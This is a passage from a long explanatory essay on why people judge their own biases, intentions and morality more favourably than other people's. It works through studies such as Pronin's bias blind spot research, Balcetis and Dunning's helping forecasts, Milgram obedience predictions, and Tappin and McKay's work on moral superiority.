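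Pronin and Kugler also found that people define bias differently for themselves than for others. They described situations to students, such as a roulette wheel landing on red four times in a row, and asked what it might mean to be biased there. Students could choose a definition based on thoughts (believing that black is due) or one based on actions (placing a large bet on black). When the gambler was "you", 68% chose the definition based on thoughts, compared with 42% when the gambler was someone called Linda. Participants also said that someone trying to detect bias in them should look at their thoughts, but that someone trying to detect it in a peer should look at the peer's behavior.

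In the last experiment, some students read an article, supposedly from the journal *Science*, about how unconscious cues steer behavior and how poorly introspection detects them. Others read an unrelated scientific article. All of them then compared their own susceptibility to bias with their classmates', in what they thought was a separate study. Those who had read about introspection showed no bias blind spot, while the others showed the usual one.

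This result is important for the two-part analysis because the article gave students no new access to their own minds and could only change how much they trusted the access they had. The article is less likely to have worked as a general warning about bias, since *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2006) reports that merely forewarning people about particular biases has had limited success. Still, reading that everyone is subject to unconscious influences also makes it awkward to claim an exemption a few minutes later. The experiment also did not test whether the students went on to make less biased judgments.

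### A challenge to the introspection account

Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, retested part of this work with 404 adults in Canada and the United States. In an experiment by Pronin and Kugler, participants said they relied more on introspection when rating their own bias and more on how people generally behave when rating others'. Mandel and colleagues' participants instead reported relying more on general behavior in both cases, though by a somewhat smaller margin when they judged themselves. People who reported a larger difference in strategy between judging themselves and judging others had slightly larger blind spots, but the correlation was only .11, accounting for about 1% of the variation.

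Much of the blind spot may have a simpler explanation. A typical questionnaire tells participants that psychologists have found a certain bias in people, then asks how strongly the average person shows it. Participants can agree out of politeness without admitting anything about themselves. As this explanation predicts, 78% of participants rated others above the midpoint of the scale, while 62% rated themselves above it, and self-ratings varied more. In the original Stanford survey, students also rated their own parents as about as unbiased as themselves. This resembles Critcher and Dunning's finding that people expect better behavior from an individual than from a population.

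The conversational account can't easily explain the experiments in which observers judged one particular test-taker or voter. The correlation of .11 is also less damaging than it looks, because it concerns why some people have larger blind spots than others. A habit that nearly everyone shared could produce a large average gap without explaining any of that variation.

Both teams asked people to report how they had reached a judgment, which is the kind of report that Nisbett and Wilson distrusted. If Nisbett and Wilson were right, neither the original reversal nor its absence is much evidence of what people did. The purple paper and the article on introspection are better evidence, because the researchers changed something and observed the effect.

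### Intentions in forecasts

When people predict their own behavior, the inner evidence that matters most is usually an intention. Koehler and Poon (2006) proposed that people start from how strongly they currently intend to do something, and so give that intention too much weight. The intention is vivid and comes to mind immediately, but people have to imagine what might weaken it before the time comes to act.

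Most people intend to give to charity, vote and finish on time, so overweighting intentions pushes nearly everyone's forecast in the same direction.

Poon, Koehler and Buehler (2014) found that reminding people how often intentions fail isn't enough to correct their forecasts. People acknowledged that circumstances could affect whether they carried out an intended action, but still gave too much weight to the intention.

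The same habit can stop people from getting help. *Good Intentions, Optimistic Self-Predictions, and Missed Opportunities* (2010) reports that self-predictions respond strongly to current intentions but hardly at all to things that make an intention easier to carry out. Someone who is already sure she will act sees little use in such aids. In *Great Expectations*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, participants typically benefited from a reminder but took one only when it was free. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on what people say about their chances, although some participants may not have cared enough about the task to pay.

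Intentions also affect how people rate their character. Kruger and Gilovich (2004) argued that people give themselves more credit for good intentions than they give others. A man who often means to visit his grandmother may consider himself a devoted grandson, while his sister judges him by how often he actually visits. In a 2006 review, Pronin likewise listed future charity and good traits among the things people overestimate in themselves because they mean well.

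Observers sometimes use inner evidence, so the self-other asymmetry is not a general refusal to consider what other people think and feel. The peers in the voting study made good use of other students' reported interest in the election, which did predict behavior. The observers in Pronin and Kugler's experiments had access to other people's thoughts, but those thoughts revealed almost nothing.

### When inner evidence deserves trust

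None of these experiments settles how reliable introspection is in ordinary life. Researchers built the situations that Nisbett and Wilson's participants faced around an influence nobody would suspect. The results show that introspection can fail but not how often it does, just as optical illusions don't show how often drivers misjudge distances. Each student also saw only one version of the instructor's interview, so introspection could not have shown her how his accent would have sounded in the other. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection to the stocking study, arguing that people who cite it against introspection have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal.

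In *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge*, an essay for the National Humanities Center, the psychologist Simine Vazire summarizes her attempts to measure where self-knowledge is good and where it isn't. Her *self-other knowledge asymmetry* model predicts that people know their inner traits, such as anxiety, better than their friends do, but that friends are better judges of visible behavior. It also predicts that friends are better judges of very desirable or undesirable traits, because people have so much at stake in their view of themselves.

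To test it, Vazire compared people's self-ratings and their friends' ratings of them with how they behaved in the laboratory. She measured anxiety by having participants give a speech to a stern-looking experimenter about what they liked and disliked about their own bodies. Coders then counted nervous movements on the video. Self-ratings were more accurate than friends' ratings for anxiety and self-esteem. Friends' ratings were more accurate for intelligence and creativity, and neither was more accurate for talkativeness and assertiveness.

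The result for anxiety is a success for introspection on a hard test, since the coders measured outward signs that friends could also have seen. It also fits the idea that inner evidence deserves more weight for some questions than for others. Feeling anxious is a large part of being an anxious person, but someone who intends to buy a flower next month may not end up buying one.

The evidence on visible behavior supports the model less well, because friends judged it only as accurately as people judged their own, and the model predicted that friends would do better. In another study, Vazire and Matthias Mehl had participants spend four days carrying a recorder that switched on at intervals. Participants' ratings of their own behavior were about as accurate overall as ratings by people close to them. Those close to them were better at judging how often they attended class, but participants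 were better at judging how often they argued, even though arguing is highly visible.

Friends and relatives were biased too, and rated the participants more favorably than the participants rated themselves. For intelligence, attractiveness and creativity, though, the people they rated highest did tend to score highest. Their ratings were further off on average than the self-ratings but ranked people more accurately, the same combination that Epley and Dunning described for self-predictions.

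## Neglect of situational forces

A student who means to help a stranger may do nothing if everyone around her does nothing. Her intention is the same whether or not other people are in the room, so a forecast based on it misses their influence. Neglecting situational forces would not by itself create a self-other gap if people neglected them equally for themselves and others. The explanation therefore has to be that people know roughly how situations affect others but exempt themselves.

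People accept that the smell of fresh cookies breaks other people's willpower and that crowds make others conform, but they think their own actions come from their intentions. Dunning calls this "misguided exceptionalism". He cites a 2010 article by Pronin and Kugler in which people thought their own futures were more open than other people's and would depend more on their desires. This tendency seems to be weaker in cultures that emphasize social roles over personal autonomy.

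To test the claim, experimenters ask for forecasts of the same behavior in two situations that differ in one respect, then observe people in both. They compare the difference between the two forecasts, which is the effect people expect the situation to have, with the difference between the actual rates. A forecaster can predict the effect correctly even if both forecasts are too high or too low by the same amount.

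### A spilled jigsaw puzzle

Balcetis and Dunning published three experiments of this kind in 2013. In one, they described to students a research assistant accidentally spilling a box of jigsaw pieces. The students estimated how likely they would be to help pick up the pieces, and what percentage of other students would help, both when alone and when sitting in a group of three. Other students then faced a real spill.

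Earlier research had shown that people help less in groups. At first nobody is sure whether to step in, and each person takes the others' hesitation as a sign that help isn't needed.

| | Alone | In a group | Effect of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-prediction | about 90% | about 90% | about 0 |
| Peer prediction | 72% | 50% | −22 points |
| Actual rate | 50% | 23% | −27 points |

Students overestimated how many other people would help, by 22 percentage points for people alone and 27 for people in a group. They therefore underestimated how much a group would discourage others from helping by only five points. When predicting their own behavior, they overestimated helping by 40 points when alone and 67 in a group, and they didn't expect the group to have any effect on them.

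The peer predictions look less accurate as proportions. Actual helping fell by more than half (27 out of 50), while the students expected it to fall by less than a third among their peers (22 out of 72). On either measure, though, they expected a substantial effect on others and almost none on themselves.

If a student really is more helpful than most people, and a strong inclination to help is harder to shift, she could justifiably expect a group to affect her less, but not to have no effect. The odds of helping are the chance of helping divided by the chance of not helping. In the peer predictions, they fall from 72/28 when alone to 50/50 in a group, which is a reduction by a factor of about 2.6. A student with a 90% chance of helping when alone has odds of 9. Dividing those by 2.6 gives odds of about 3.5, or a 78% chance. Even if she was right about how helpful she was, her own view of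 how groups affect people should have lowered her forecast by about 12 points.

The students can't have failed to notice the group, because they considered both versions. They may have taken this as a hint that the group was supposed to matter, which could have inflated the effect they predicted for others. But they had the same hint when they predicted their own behavior, and it made no difference to those predictions.

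Ignoring the group doesn't explain the whole error, because self-predictions were 40 points too high even for students who were alone. Other pressures, such as being in a hurry or feeling awkward about interfering, might have affected students in both versions. The experiment didn't vary these pressures, so it can't show whether students neglected them too.

### Mood, anonymity and a budgeting service

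In another of the three experiments, students could donate part of their participation fee to charity after watching either a funny video or a boring one. Jarrett reports that students in a bad mood gave 23% less. Forecasters expected a bad mood to reduce other people's donations, though by less than it did, and expected their own donations to stay the same. In the last experiment, students marked their own quizzes and cheated more when they were anonymous. Forecasters again partly anticipated this for others but not for themselves.

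Dunning's account of situational forces includes internal ones that a person can't control, such as a bad mood. Looking inward wouldn't have helped the forecasters much, because people in an ordinary mood can't examine a bad mood they will be in later. But they could have used their general knowledge that bad moods make people less generous to predict their own behavior, as they did for other people.

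The group, the boring video and anonymity all made people behave worse. Someone who wanted to think well of herself would deny being affected by any of them, so these experiments can't separate situational neglect from self-enhancement. A better test would use a situation that helps people do what they already want.

In *Good Intentions, Optimistic Self-Predictions, and Missed Opportunities*, Koehler, White and John offered people trying to keep to a monthly budget a service that gave them savings tips and monitored their finances. According to Dunning, people expected the service to make almost no difference to their own chances of success, because they thought those depended on how strongly they intended to save. Others expected it to raise other people's chances by 17 percentage points. When the researchers randomly assigned some people to the service, it raised the success rate by about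 11 points.

Vanity is a less natural explanation here, because expecting to benefit from the service doesn't mean admitting to bad behavior. It could still play a part, since some people dislike admitting that they need help. People who were already almost certain of success would also have had little room to raise their forecasts. The jigsaw experiment doesn't have this problem, because a forecast of 90% had plenty of room to fall.

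People's forecasts of their own behavior can be far too high even when morality isn't involved. The Conversation's *The road to failure is paved with good intentions*, an article by one of the researchers involved, describes a telephone survey in which people named a household task or leisure activity they wanted to complete within three months, such as painting the living room. On average they gave themselves a two-thirds chance of completing it, and 31% did. The survey is weaker evidence for situational neglect than the budgeting study, because it didn't compare two situations or ask about other people.

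### Predicting obedience

People have a limited understanding of how situations affect others, most clearly when they predict obedience. In experiments that Stanley Milgram first published in 1963, an experimenter told volunteers to give a man a stronger electric shock each time he answered a question wrongly. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers weren't told. The machine's 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts. In one version, according to The Psychologist, 26 of the 40 volunteers (65%) continued to the last switch.

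In *Milgram shock-study imaginal replication*, Mazzocco and Reitler (2025) had 414 adults read an account of the experiment and predict where they and the average person would stop. In the study's script, *Basic Instructions for Participants*, they asked readers to imagine themselves in the situation as vividly as they could. The script includes the fact that the man receiving the shocks has had heart trouble, and the experimenter's four replies to anyone who wants to stop, such as "The experiment requires you to continue". Half of the participants also read that 65% of the people in the real experiment had given the maximum shock.

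On average, participants thought they would stop at about switch 7 (105 volts) and the average person at about switch 12 (180 volts), according to Neuroscience News' *Most People Overestimate Their Moral Courage Under Pressure*, which reproduces the university's announcement. Participants who had read the 65% figure predicted significantly more obedience from the average person than the others did, but not significantly more from themselves.

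Both predictions were far too low. If 65% of volunteers reached switch 30, the average stopping point was at least 0.65 × 30 = 19.5, even if the rest pressed none. The peer prediction was therefore at least 7 switches too low and the self-prediction at least 12. This compares people in 2025 with volunteers in the 1960s, but social change probably doesn't explain the gap, because a recent partial replication in Poland found 90% obedience.

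Most of Milgram's volunteers said they had believed the shocks were real, and according to Scientific American, obedient and disobedient volunteers reported very similar levels of belief. This counts against the objection that the forecasters imagined real shocks, while the volunteers guessed that the shocks were fake and so had no reason to stop.

People don't always know how situations affect others. They seem to understand familiar pressures, such as a bad mood or a passive group, better than they understand an insistent experimenter in a laboratory. Obedience may also be unusually hard to predict. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) recounts psychologist Lee Ross's 1977 argument that demonstrations like Milgram's would seem obvious if people already recognized how strong situations are. Experiments become famous partly because their results surprise people, so they are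 a poor sample for judging how well people predict each other in general.

### Does learning about Milgram change self-predictions?

Grzyb and Dolinski (2017) asked almost the same question in an earlier Polish study, *Beliefs about Obedience Levels in Studies Conducted within the Milgram Paradigm*. They showed 564 adults a six-minute presentation on the experiment without revealing its results. They report average predicted stopping points of 102 volts for the self and 182 for the average person, very close to the American figures. These averages give the 89 participants who already knew of the experiment as much total weight as the 475 who didn't. Counting every participant equally gives about 97 and 167 volts.

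| Average predicted stopping point | Had not heard of the experiment | Had heard of it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self | 94 volts | 111 volts | +17 |
| Average person | 161 volts | 203 volts | +42 |

Grzyb and Dolinski conclude that knowing about Milgram changes what people expect of others but has essentially no effect on what they expect of themselves. Their data don't support a conclusion that strong. The 17-volt difference in what people expected of themselves was not statistically significant, but one group had only 89 people, so the result is compatible with a true difference more than twice as large. The key test is whether this difference is smaller than the one for others. The two are about 25 volts apart, with a margin of error of about the same size, according to a rough calculation from the published figures.

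Kahneman and Tversky's rule allows self-predictions to move less than peer predictions, so it also makes the Polish figures look less irrational. Self-predictions were 17 volts higher and peer predictions 42 volts higher, as a weight of about 0.6 on personal evidence would produce. That weight is probably too high for people who have never been in such an experiment, but it still leaves substantial weight on Milgram's results.

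Mazzocco and Reitler's experiment is better evidence, because they chose at random who read the 65% figure. People who have already heard of Milgram may differ from those who haven't in education or attitude to authority. The experiment detected no effect of the information on self-predictions, but with 414 people it could have missed a small one.

It also doesn't show that situational neglect was the cause. The 65% figure is a base rate, so ignoring it is also base-rate neglect. The two explanations generally overlap because the rate of helping among people in groups already includes whatever effect the group has. Anyone who started from that rate would account for the group's influence without having to think about why the group matters.

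### Forecasts before an act and explanations after it

These results seem to contradict the *actor-observer asymmetry*, which Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed in the early 1970s. According to this idea, people explain their own acts by the situation and other people's by character. A man who trips blames the uneven pavement, while a passer-by thinks he is clumsy. If people consider the situation when they explain their own acts, it is strange that they leave it out when they predict what they will do.

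The observer's half of the asymmetry is much like the *correspondence bias*, the tendency to infer a person's lasting traits from behavior that the situation fully explains. Gilbert and Malone describe an experiment by Jones and Victor Harris, published in 1967, in which students read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Some learned that a debate coach had told the writer which side to defend. They still thought the writer believed some of what the essay said, but drew much weaker conclusions than students who thought the writer had chosen freely.

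Gilbert and Malone argue that several different errors produce this bias. An observer may not know about the pressure, or may underestimate how strongly it affects people. Her expectations may make the act look more extreme than it was. Or she may judge the person's character first and then adjust too little for the situation. The low forecasts of obedience are a good example of underestimating a known pressure.

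A person can predict other people's behavior well and still show the correspondence bias, because judging character requires a different inference. It means working back from one act to what kind of person someone is, whereas prediction starts with the situation and estimates how many people will act a certain way.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of all students are kind. In a group, 33% of the kind students help and 13% of the others do, which gives the 23% that Balcetis and Dunning observed. If a student in a group doesn't help, the chance that she is kind is

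(0.5 × 0.67) ÷ 0.77 = 44%

The student's failure to help should lower an observer's estimate only from 50% to 44%. An observer who had correctly predicted that 23% would help in this situation would still misjudge the student by deciding that she was callous.

The actor's half of the asymmetry is less well supported than its fame suggests. Bertram Malle combined the published studies in a 2006 meta-analysis, and the average effect was zero after he corrected for possible publication bias. For decades, researchers had cited a handful of favorable studies and neglected many that found no asymmetry or the opposite. The asymmetry held for negative events but reversed for positive ones. People tended to blame the situation when something went badly and credit themselves when it went well.

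The remaining asymmetry doesn't conflict with the forecasts. Someone who predicts that she will help is imagining a good act, which she attributes to herself. If she later fails to help, she mentions the group to explain a bad act. Her forecast and her explanation differ partly because they concern different behavior.

Experiencing a situation also seems to change what people know. Balcetis and Dunning studied this in four experiments published in 2008. People predicting who would give to charity thought it depended on character and attitudes. Dunning reports that they put more emphasis on the situation once they had the chance to give. Participants with no firsthand experience of a situation also drew more extreme and more mistaken conclusions about the personalities of other people in it.

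People who had failed to give judged others more accurately afterward, which suggests that they had learned something about the pressure by feeling it. If they were only making excuses, they would have no particular reason to become more accurate. Excuses could still have played a part, because someone who has just kept her money has a motive to say that keeping it reveals little about a person.

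The 2008 results also suggest that the student forecasters in the jigsaw experiment were a little less shrewd than they seemed. People who thought of giving as a matter of character didn't spontaneously consider the situation, even when thinking about others. The students compared a person alone with a person in a group, which may have reminded them that the situation matters, something they knew but wouldn't otherwise have used.

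People who blame the situation afterwards often don't allow for it in their next forecast, because they treat what happened as a one-off. The students in Buehler and colleagues' study treated their past delays this way. Similarly, a student who walked past the spilled jigsaw can truthfully say that she held back because nobody else moved, and still be 90% sure that she will help next time.

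## Self-enhancement motives and their rivals

Most people would rather think of themselves as generous than selfish, and this wish alone might explain why students predict that they will help a stranger or buy a charity flower. They may know how often other people do these things and fully understand the situation, but dislike the idea that they would behave like everyone else.

Self-enhancement is plausible but hard to test. It predicts errors that favor the self, and so does overweighting intentions, because most people's intentions are good. It should also have more effect on traits that matter to people, and on traits vague enough for them to choose a flattering definition. Its most distinctive prediction is that the error depends on how secure a person feels. Someone protecting her self-esteem should flatter herself more after a failure, whereas someone who forgets the base rate should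 do so regardless of how she feels.

### The better-than-average effect

Discussions of self-enhancement usually start from the well-documented better-than-average effect. The first meta-analysis of it, *The better-than-average effect in comparative self-evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019), combines 291 samples from 124 articles, with more than 950,000 participants. For example, when Tappin and McKay asked Americans how well the word "honest" described people in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* (2016), the average answer on a 7-point scale was 5.9 for themselves and 4.4 for the average person.

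Someone who claims to be better than average may be right. In a 1977 survey, 94% of college professors said they did above-average work, which looks impossible if they all define good work the same way. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995), in *A New Look at Motivated Inference*, point out that people can define it differently. If one professor values clear lectures and another values time with students, each may be better than most by her own definition. Earlier work by Dunning found no noticeable bias on traits that leave people little choice of definition, such as punctuality.

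People rate themselves more favorably on vague traits than on specific ones, but this doesn't establish that they are motivated to flatter themselves. They may also interpret vague traits differently because their experiences differ. Drivers from a big city and drivers from the country, for example, face different demands, so they learn different skills and form different ideas of what good driving is.

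*Social Perception of Self-Enhancement Bias and Error* distinguishes between believing that one is better than average (bias) and believing this when it is false (error). In earlier research by the same team, about half of the participants showed the bias, but only a minority made the error.

The article also gives a reason to doubt that people claim moral superiority to impress others. Its participants read about people who took a test and then guessed whether their own scores were above average. Participants tended to see anyone who claimed to be above average as less moral, even when the claim was true. A student who wanted an experimenter to admire her character would therefore do better to be modest, although she might not know that. If people have a motive for claiming moral superiority, it is probably the wish to look good to themselves.

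### Above average on easy tasks, below average on hard ones

According to Moore and Small, people rate themselves below average at juggling and at coping with the death of a loved one. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) cites a study in which participants imagined competing against a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. On average, they gave themselves a 6% chance of winning. Vanity can't explain why they ignored that their opponents presumably knew just as little.

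Both pairs of researchers explain these results without motives. Before doing a task, people have some expectation of how it will go, called a *prior*. Doing the task gives them evidence, and they move their estimates away from the prior. They have good evidence about their own performance but only indirect evidence about other people's, so their estimates of others stay closer to the prior. The calculation has the same form as Kahneman and Tversky's rule:

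estimate = prior + weight × (evidence − prior)

Suppose a student expects that she and everyone else will score 5 out of 10 on a quiz. Afterwards she has a correct impression of how she did. She gives that impression a weight of 0.9 when estimating her own score, because she might be wrong about a question or two. She gives it a weight of 0.7 when estimating other people's scores, because the quiz may have suited her more or less than it suited them. If everyone scores 9, she estimates her own score at 5 + 0.9 × 4 = 8.6 and other people's at 5 + 0.7 × 4 = 7.8.

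| Quiz | Everyone's actual score | Her estimate for herself | Her estimate for others | Her conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 8.6 | 7.8 | 0.8 points better than others |
| Hard | 1 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 0.8 points worse than others |

On the easy quiz, she slightly underestimates her own score but thinks she beat the others. On the hard quiz, she overestimates her score but thinks she did worse than everyone else. Both conclusions are reasonable given what she knows, although they are false.

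Moore and Healy found this pattern in a study of 82 people. Each person took 18 ten-question quizzes and estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. Before the quizzes, they expected an average score of 5.36 both for themselves and for the other person.

| Quiz | Actual score | Estimate of own score | Error about standing relative to the other person |
|---|---|---|---|
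| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | 0.48 points too high |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.04 points too high |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 1.36 points too low |

The theory can also explain why women greatly overestimate their own chance of getting breast cancer, yet think they are at less risk than other women. Most women never get the disease, so avoiding it is like an easy quiz. A woman who is unsure about her own risk and even less sure about other women's will overestimate both, but she will overestimate theirs by more and so think her own risk is lower.

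If better information is the cause, the effect should appear even when the self isn't involved. Moore and Small had 113 people estimate the quiz scores of two strangers after seeing the completed answers of only one. On an easy quiz, participants put the stranger whose answers they had seen about a point ahead of the other. On a hard quiz, they put that stranger about a fifth of a point behind. The second difference may be small because participants didn't know the correct answers and so couldn't tell how badly the stranger had done. But they had no reason to flatter either stranger, so the experiment shows that unequal information can produce both effects.

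Another of Moore and Small's experiments produced a result that a motive may explain better than differences in information. Students guessed people's weights from photographs, and some then learned the average score of earlier participants but not their own. Since these students knew more about others than about themselves, they should have expected to be below average on the easy version of the task. Instead, they estimated their own score at 8.4 out of 10 and others' at 7.9, although the average they had seen was 8.8. Moore and Small suspect self-enhancement, which they say has the most influence when people know how others did but not how they did themselves.

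### How much moral superiority is defensible

Tappin and McKay tried to subtract the part of the gap that unequal information can justify. Their 270 participants rated themselves and the average person on 30 traits, and rated how desirable each trait was. Ten traits concerned morality (such as "honest" and "deceptive"), ten *agency*, or getting things done ("competent", "lazy"), and ten sociability ("warm", "rude").

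For each participant, Tappin and McKay calculated how steeply ratings rose with a trait's desirability. A slope of 0.76 means that a trait one point more desirable gets a rating 0.76 points higher. A steeper slope for oneself than for the average person indicates a more favorable view of oneself.

Part of that difference is legitimate. Someone who knows little about other people can use herself as a guide to them, but only to the extent that people resemble one another. Tappin and McKay measured this resemblance by how closely each participant's self-ratings followed the group's average self-ratings. The coefficient averaged .52 for sociability but .85 for moral traits, because nearly everybody claims the same virtues.

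A sensible participant's slope for other people should equal her own slope multiplied by this coefficient. The slope she could justify for herself is therefore her slope for others divided by the coefficient, which for morality is 0.21 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.25.

| Traits | Slope for the average person | Coefficient | Defensible slope for oneself | Actual slope for oneself | People above their defensible slope |
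|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.21 | .85 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 90% |
| Agency | 0.21 | .73 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 81% |
| Sociability | 0.30 | .52 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 50% |

Unequal information accounts for the whole gap in sociability, where as many people fell below the defensible slope as above it, but for less than a tenth of the gap in morality. Participants considered the word "sociable" very desirable but still rated themselves lower on it than the average person, so they weren't claiming every good quality they could.

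Tappin and McKay call the remainder irrational in the sense that a participant's two sets of ratings don't fit together. She calls herself honest, and almost everyone else does the same, but she doesn't take this into account when she rates the average person. She could make that mistake without any wish to feel superior, just by not thinking about how other people would describe themselves.

The method also can't show which of the two ratings is wrong, because it uses people's self-ratings as the standard for what people are like. In the daffodil study, 83% of students said they would buy a flower, so by this standard their prediction that 56% of their peers would buy one would be 27 points too low. It was actually 13 points too high. Tappin and McKay acknowledge that self-ratings may not reflect someone's real moral character. They argue that people can be moral in so many ways that one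 person's claim is usually as good as another's, but this defense doesn't apply to a question about buying a flower.

They also suggest that underestimating other people's morality could be prudent, since trusting a dishonest person may do more harm than distrusting an honest one. That might explain low ratings of the average person's character, but it doesn't fit the charity and voting forecasts, where people overestimated their peers too.

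### Why unequal information can't explain the forecasts

The information account can explain why people misjudge where they stand relative to others. It has much more trouble with how far their forecasts miss the actual rate. If the evidence is right on average, the formula for an estimate implies that

level error = (1 − weight) × (prior − actual rate)

The prior and the actual rate are the same for oneself and for others, but the weight is larger for oneself. The errors about oneself and about others should therefore go in the same direction, and the error about oneself should be smaller.

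The errors went in the same direction in the daffodil, Prisoner's Dilemma and voting studies, but their relative sizes were the reverse of what was predicted. The error about oneself was three to eight times as large as the error about peers, and no choice of prior can produce that.

A defender of the account could change one of its assumptions. People might start from a higher prior for themselves. Moore and Healy's model allows this, but the higher prior needs an explanation, and self-enhancement is a natural candidate. Alternatively, people's evidence about themselves might be misleading. Moore and Healy assume that a person's impression of her own score is right on average, which is roughly true after a quiz. An intention to buy a daffodil is a much poorer guide to whether she will buy one. Giving that intention a large weight is the introspection illusion, which doesn't require vanity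 either.

The model describes what people believe after a task, when they have seen how it went. Before taking a trivia quiz, Moore and Healy's participants expected to do no better than anyone else, whereas the students in the charity study expected to outdo their peers a month before the sale. One difference may be that doing well on a trivia quiz has little to do with a person's character.

Moore and Healy acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover the effects of motives, which they consider real. They cite evidence that people lower their forecasts of their own performance as a task approaches, and when the task is real rather than hypothetical. A student answering a questionnaire about a flower sale next month has neither reason for caution. But motives may not be the cause, because people may also think about a task in more detail when they know they will have to do it.

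### Putting self-esteem under pressure

To show that a motive has an effect, experimenters need to change the motive and keep everything else the same. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman did this in three experiments that measured how much Cornell students favored their own characteristics when judging what leads to success.

In the first, 16 students expected to play a therapist in front of a group, and another 16 expected only to watch. While they waited, they all read about a successful therapist called Beth. She was tall, the youngest in her family and good at verbal tests, and she had led student activities. The students rated how much each characteristic had helped her, then reported which ones they had themselves. Those about to play the therapist rated characteristics they shared with Beth as about half a standard deviation (0.47) more important than ones they didn't share. The observers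 showed a slight difference in the other direction (−0.14).

In the second experiment, 24 students took a word test that supposedly measured a fixed intellectual ability and would soon be part of graduate school entrance exams. Some got easy questions and were told they were in the top 15% nationally, while the others got very hard ones and were told they were in the bottom 30%. During a break, they filled in what they thought was an unrelated questionnaire about someone who had been married for 25 years. Students who had failed rated the characteristics they shared with this person as more helpful to the marriage than those they didn't share, by 0.67 standard deviations. For those who had succeeded, the difference was 0.11.

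These students described themselves after the manipulation, so they might have adjusted their self-descriptions rather than their theories of success. The third experiment ruled this out by collecting self-descriptions from 20 students a week or two earlier. After the same word test, each student rated imaginary people whose traits came from those descriptions. Students who had failed rated a person similar to themselves 1.1 points higher on a 7-point scale than a dissimilar one. Students who had succeeded rated the two about equally. The preference disappeared when students rated people based on another student's self-description, so it wasn't just a preference for more attractive traits.

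A mistake about evidence wouldn't obviously depend on a test score, so these results are the most direct support for a motive. But the samples were tiny, and in each experiment the difference between the two groups only just reached statistical significance. Dunning and colleagues also stopped testing after a planned first wave of participants because the effects were already significant. Stopping when the results look good makes chance findings more likely, though they present it as a sign of how strong the effects are.

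The experiments also had no neutral group, so failure may have made students more self-serving, or success may have made them less so. The observers in the therapist experiment came closest to a neutral group, since nobody had praised or criticized them, and they showed no self-serving pattern. This surprised Dunning and colleagues, because earlier studies had often found that people defined success in self-serving ways even when nothing threatened their self-esteem. They suggest that people may repair their self-esteem when something damages it, rather than take every chance to raise it.

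If self-enhancement depends on a threat, it would be a poor explanation for most of the forecasts. The students who predicted they would buy daffodils were sitting in a classroom, and they overestimated themselves even though nothing had happened to threaten them. Perhaps the question itself was a small threat, since a truthful "no" would have meant admitting to selfishness. Dunning and colleagues measured opinions about therapists, marriages and strangers rather than people's forecasts of their own behavior. A better test would have some students fail a task and others do a neutral one, ask all of them what they would donate, and then compare their answers with what they gave.

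### Why morality in particular

The gap is larger for morality than for ability, which fits a self-enhancement motive if people care more about being good than about being clever. Liang, Dondeyne and colleagues (2024), in *Moral vs Agentic Self-Superiority and Self-Esteem*, found this difference among 134 Belgian students. On a scale from −3 (much less than the average peer) to +3 (much more), the students rated themselves 0.92 on moral traits and 0.22 on agency.

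Participants rated moral traits about as ambiguous as agency traits (4.29 and 4.31 on a 7-point scale). They did think moral traits were harder to check, which should make them easier to exaggerate. But in a second study, Liang and colleagues found that this narrowed the difference between morality and agency rather than helping to explain it. Part of the difference came from people seeing moral traits as more under their control. That is compatible with a self-enhancement motive, since people can take credit for what they control. Moore and Healy have another explanation for why control matters. People know no more about their own future luck than about other people's, so they have better information about themselves only when they control the outcome.

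The evidence on self-esteem fits the self-enhancement motive less well. If people inflated their virtues to feel good about themselves, those who inflated them most should have higher self-esteem. Tappin and McKay found no such correlation for the irrational part of moral superiority (r = −.02), but did find one for agency (.30) and sociability (.25). Liang and colleagues likewise found a correlation of .01 for morality and .39 for agency. Even their participants with low self-esteem thought they were more moral than their peers.

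These correlations don't rule out a self-enhancement motive. Nearly everyone in Tappin and McKay's study overrated their own morality, so overrating it may not distinguish people with high self-esteem from those with low self-esteem. People who feel inferior in other respects might also hold on to their belief in their own decency. But the correlations give no reason to think that believing oneself morally superior serves to support self-esteem.

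People also seem more eager to deny being bad than to claim to be especially good. *Moral Self-Superiority and Self-Other Judgments* (Avendaño, Hoorens and Hodges, 2026) reports three studies with 922 participants, who thought they were less likely than an acquaintance to do something bad, but no more likely to do something good. Prompting people to think of themselves as morally superior widened the gap for bad actions. Chicago Booth's *Holier Than Thou?* describes a similar asymmetry and attributes it to people judging themselves by their intentions and others by their actions. The pattern is therefore consistent with either a wish to avoid guilt or a mistake about how much intentions matter.

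The finding about good actions seems to conflict with the charity studies, in which people expected to be more generous than their peers. The conflict may partly reflect whom people compared themselves with, because Avendaño and colleagues asked about one acquaintance rather than a whole group of students.

### A threshold for being a decent person

People who rate themselves as more moral than others may think others are bad or merely less good, and the gap between the ratings can't distinguish these views. To tell them apart, André Vaz, André Mata and Clayton Critcher used a *moral threshold* in *Absolute moral perceptions of the self and others* (2026). They asked participants how often a person could do something bad, such as littering, or fail to do something good, such as helping someone in need, before no longer counting as moral. The researchers then compared this threshold with how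 often participants thought they themselves and others did these things.

Participants put themselves clearly above the threshold and groups, such as the other participants or people in society, below it. But they put a person picked at random from the same group above it, even when they knew nothing about that person except an ID number, according to Kara-Yakoubian (2026) in *The psychological reason we judge groups much more harshly than individuals*.

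Dunning's students defined success to suit themselves. Participants in the first study could not similarly set themselves a low threshold, because one group set the thresholds and a different group reported on their own behavior.

The judgments of groups and individuals can't both be right, and Critcher and Dunning found the same inconsistency at Yale. But this inconsistency explains only part of the self-other gap, because participants still judged themselves more favorably than they judged an individual stranger.

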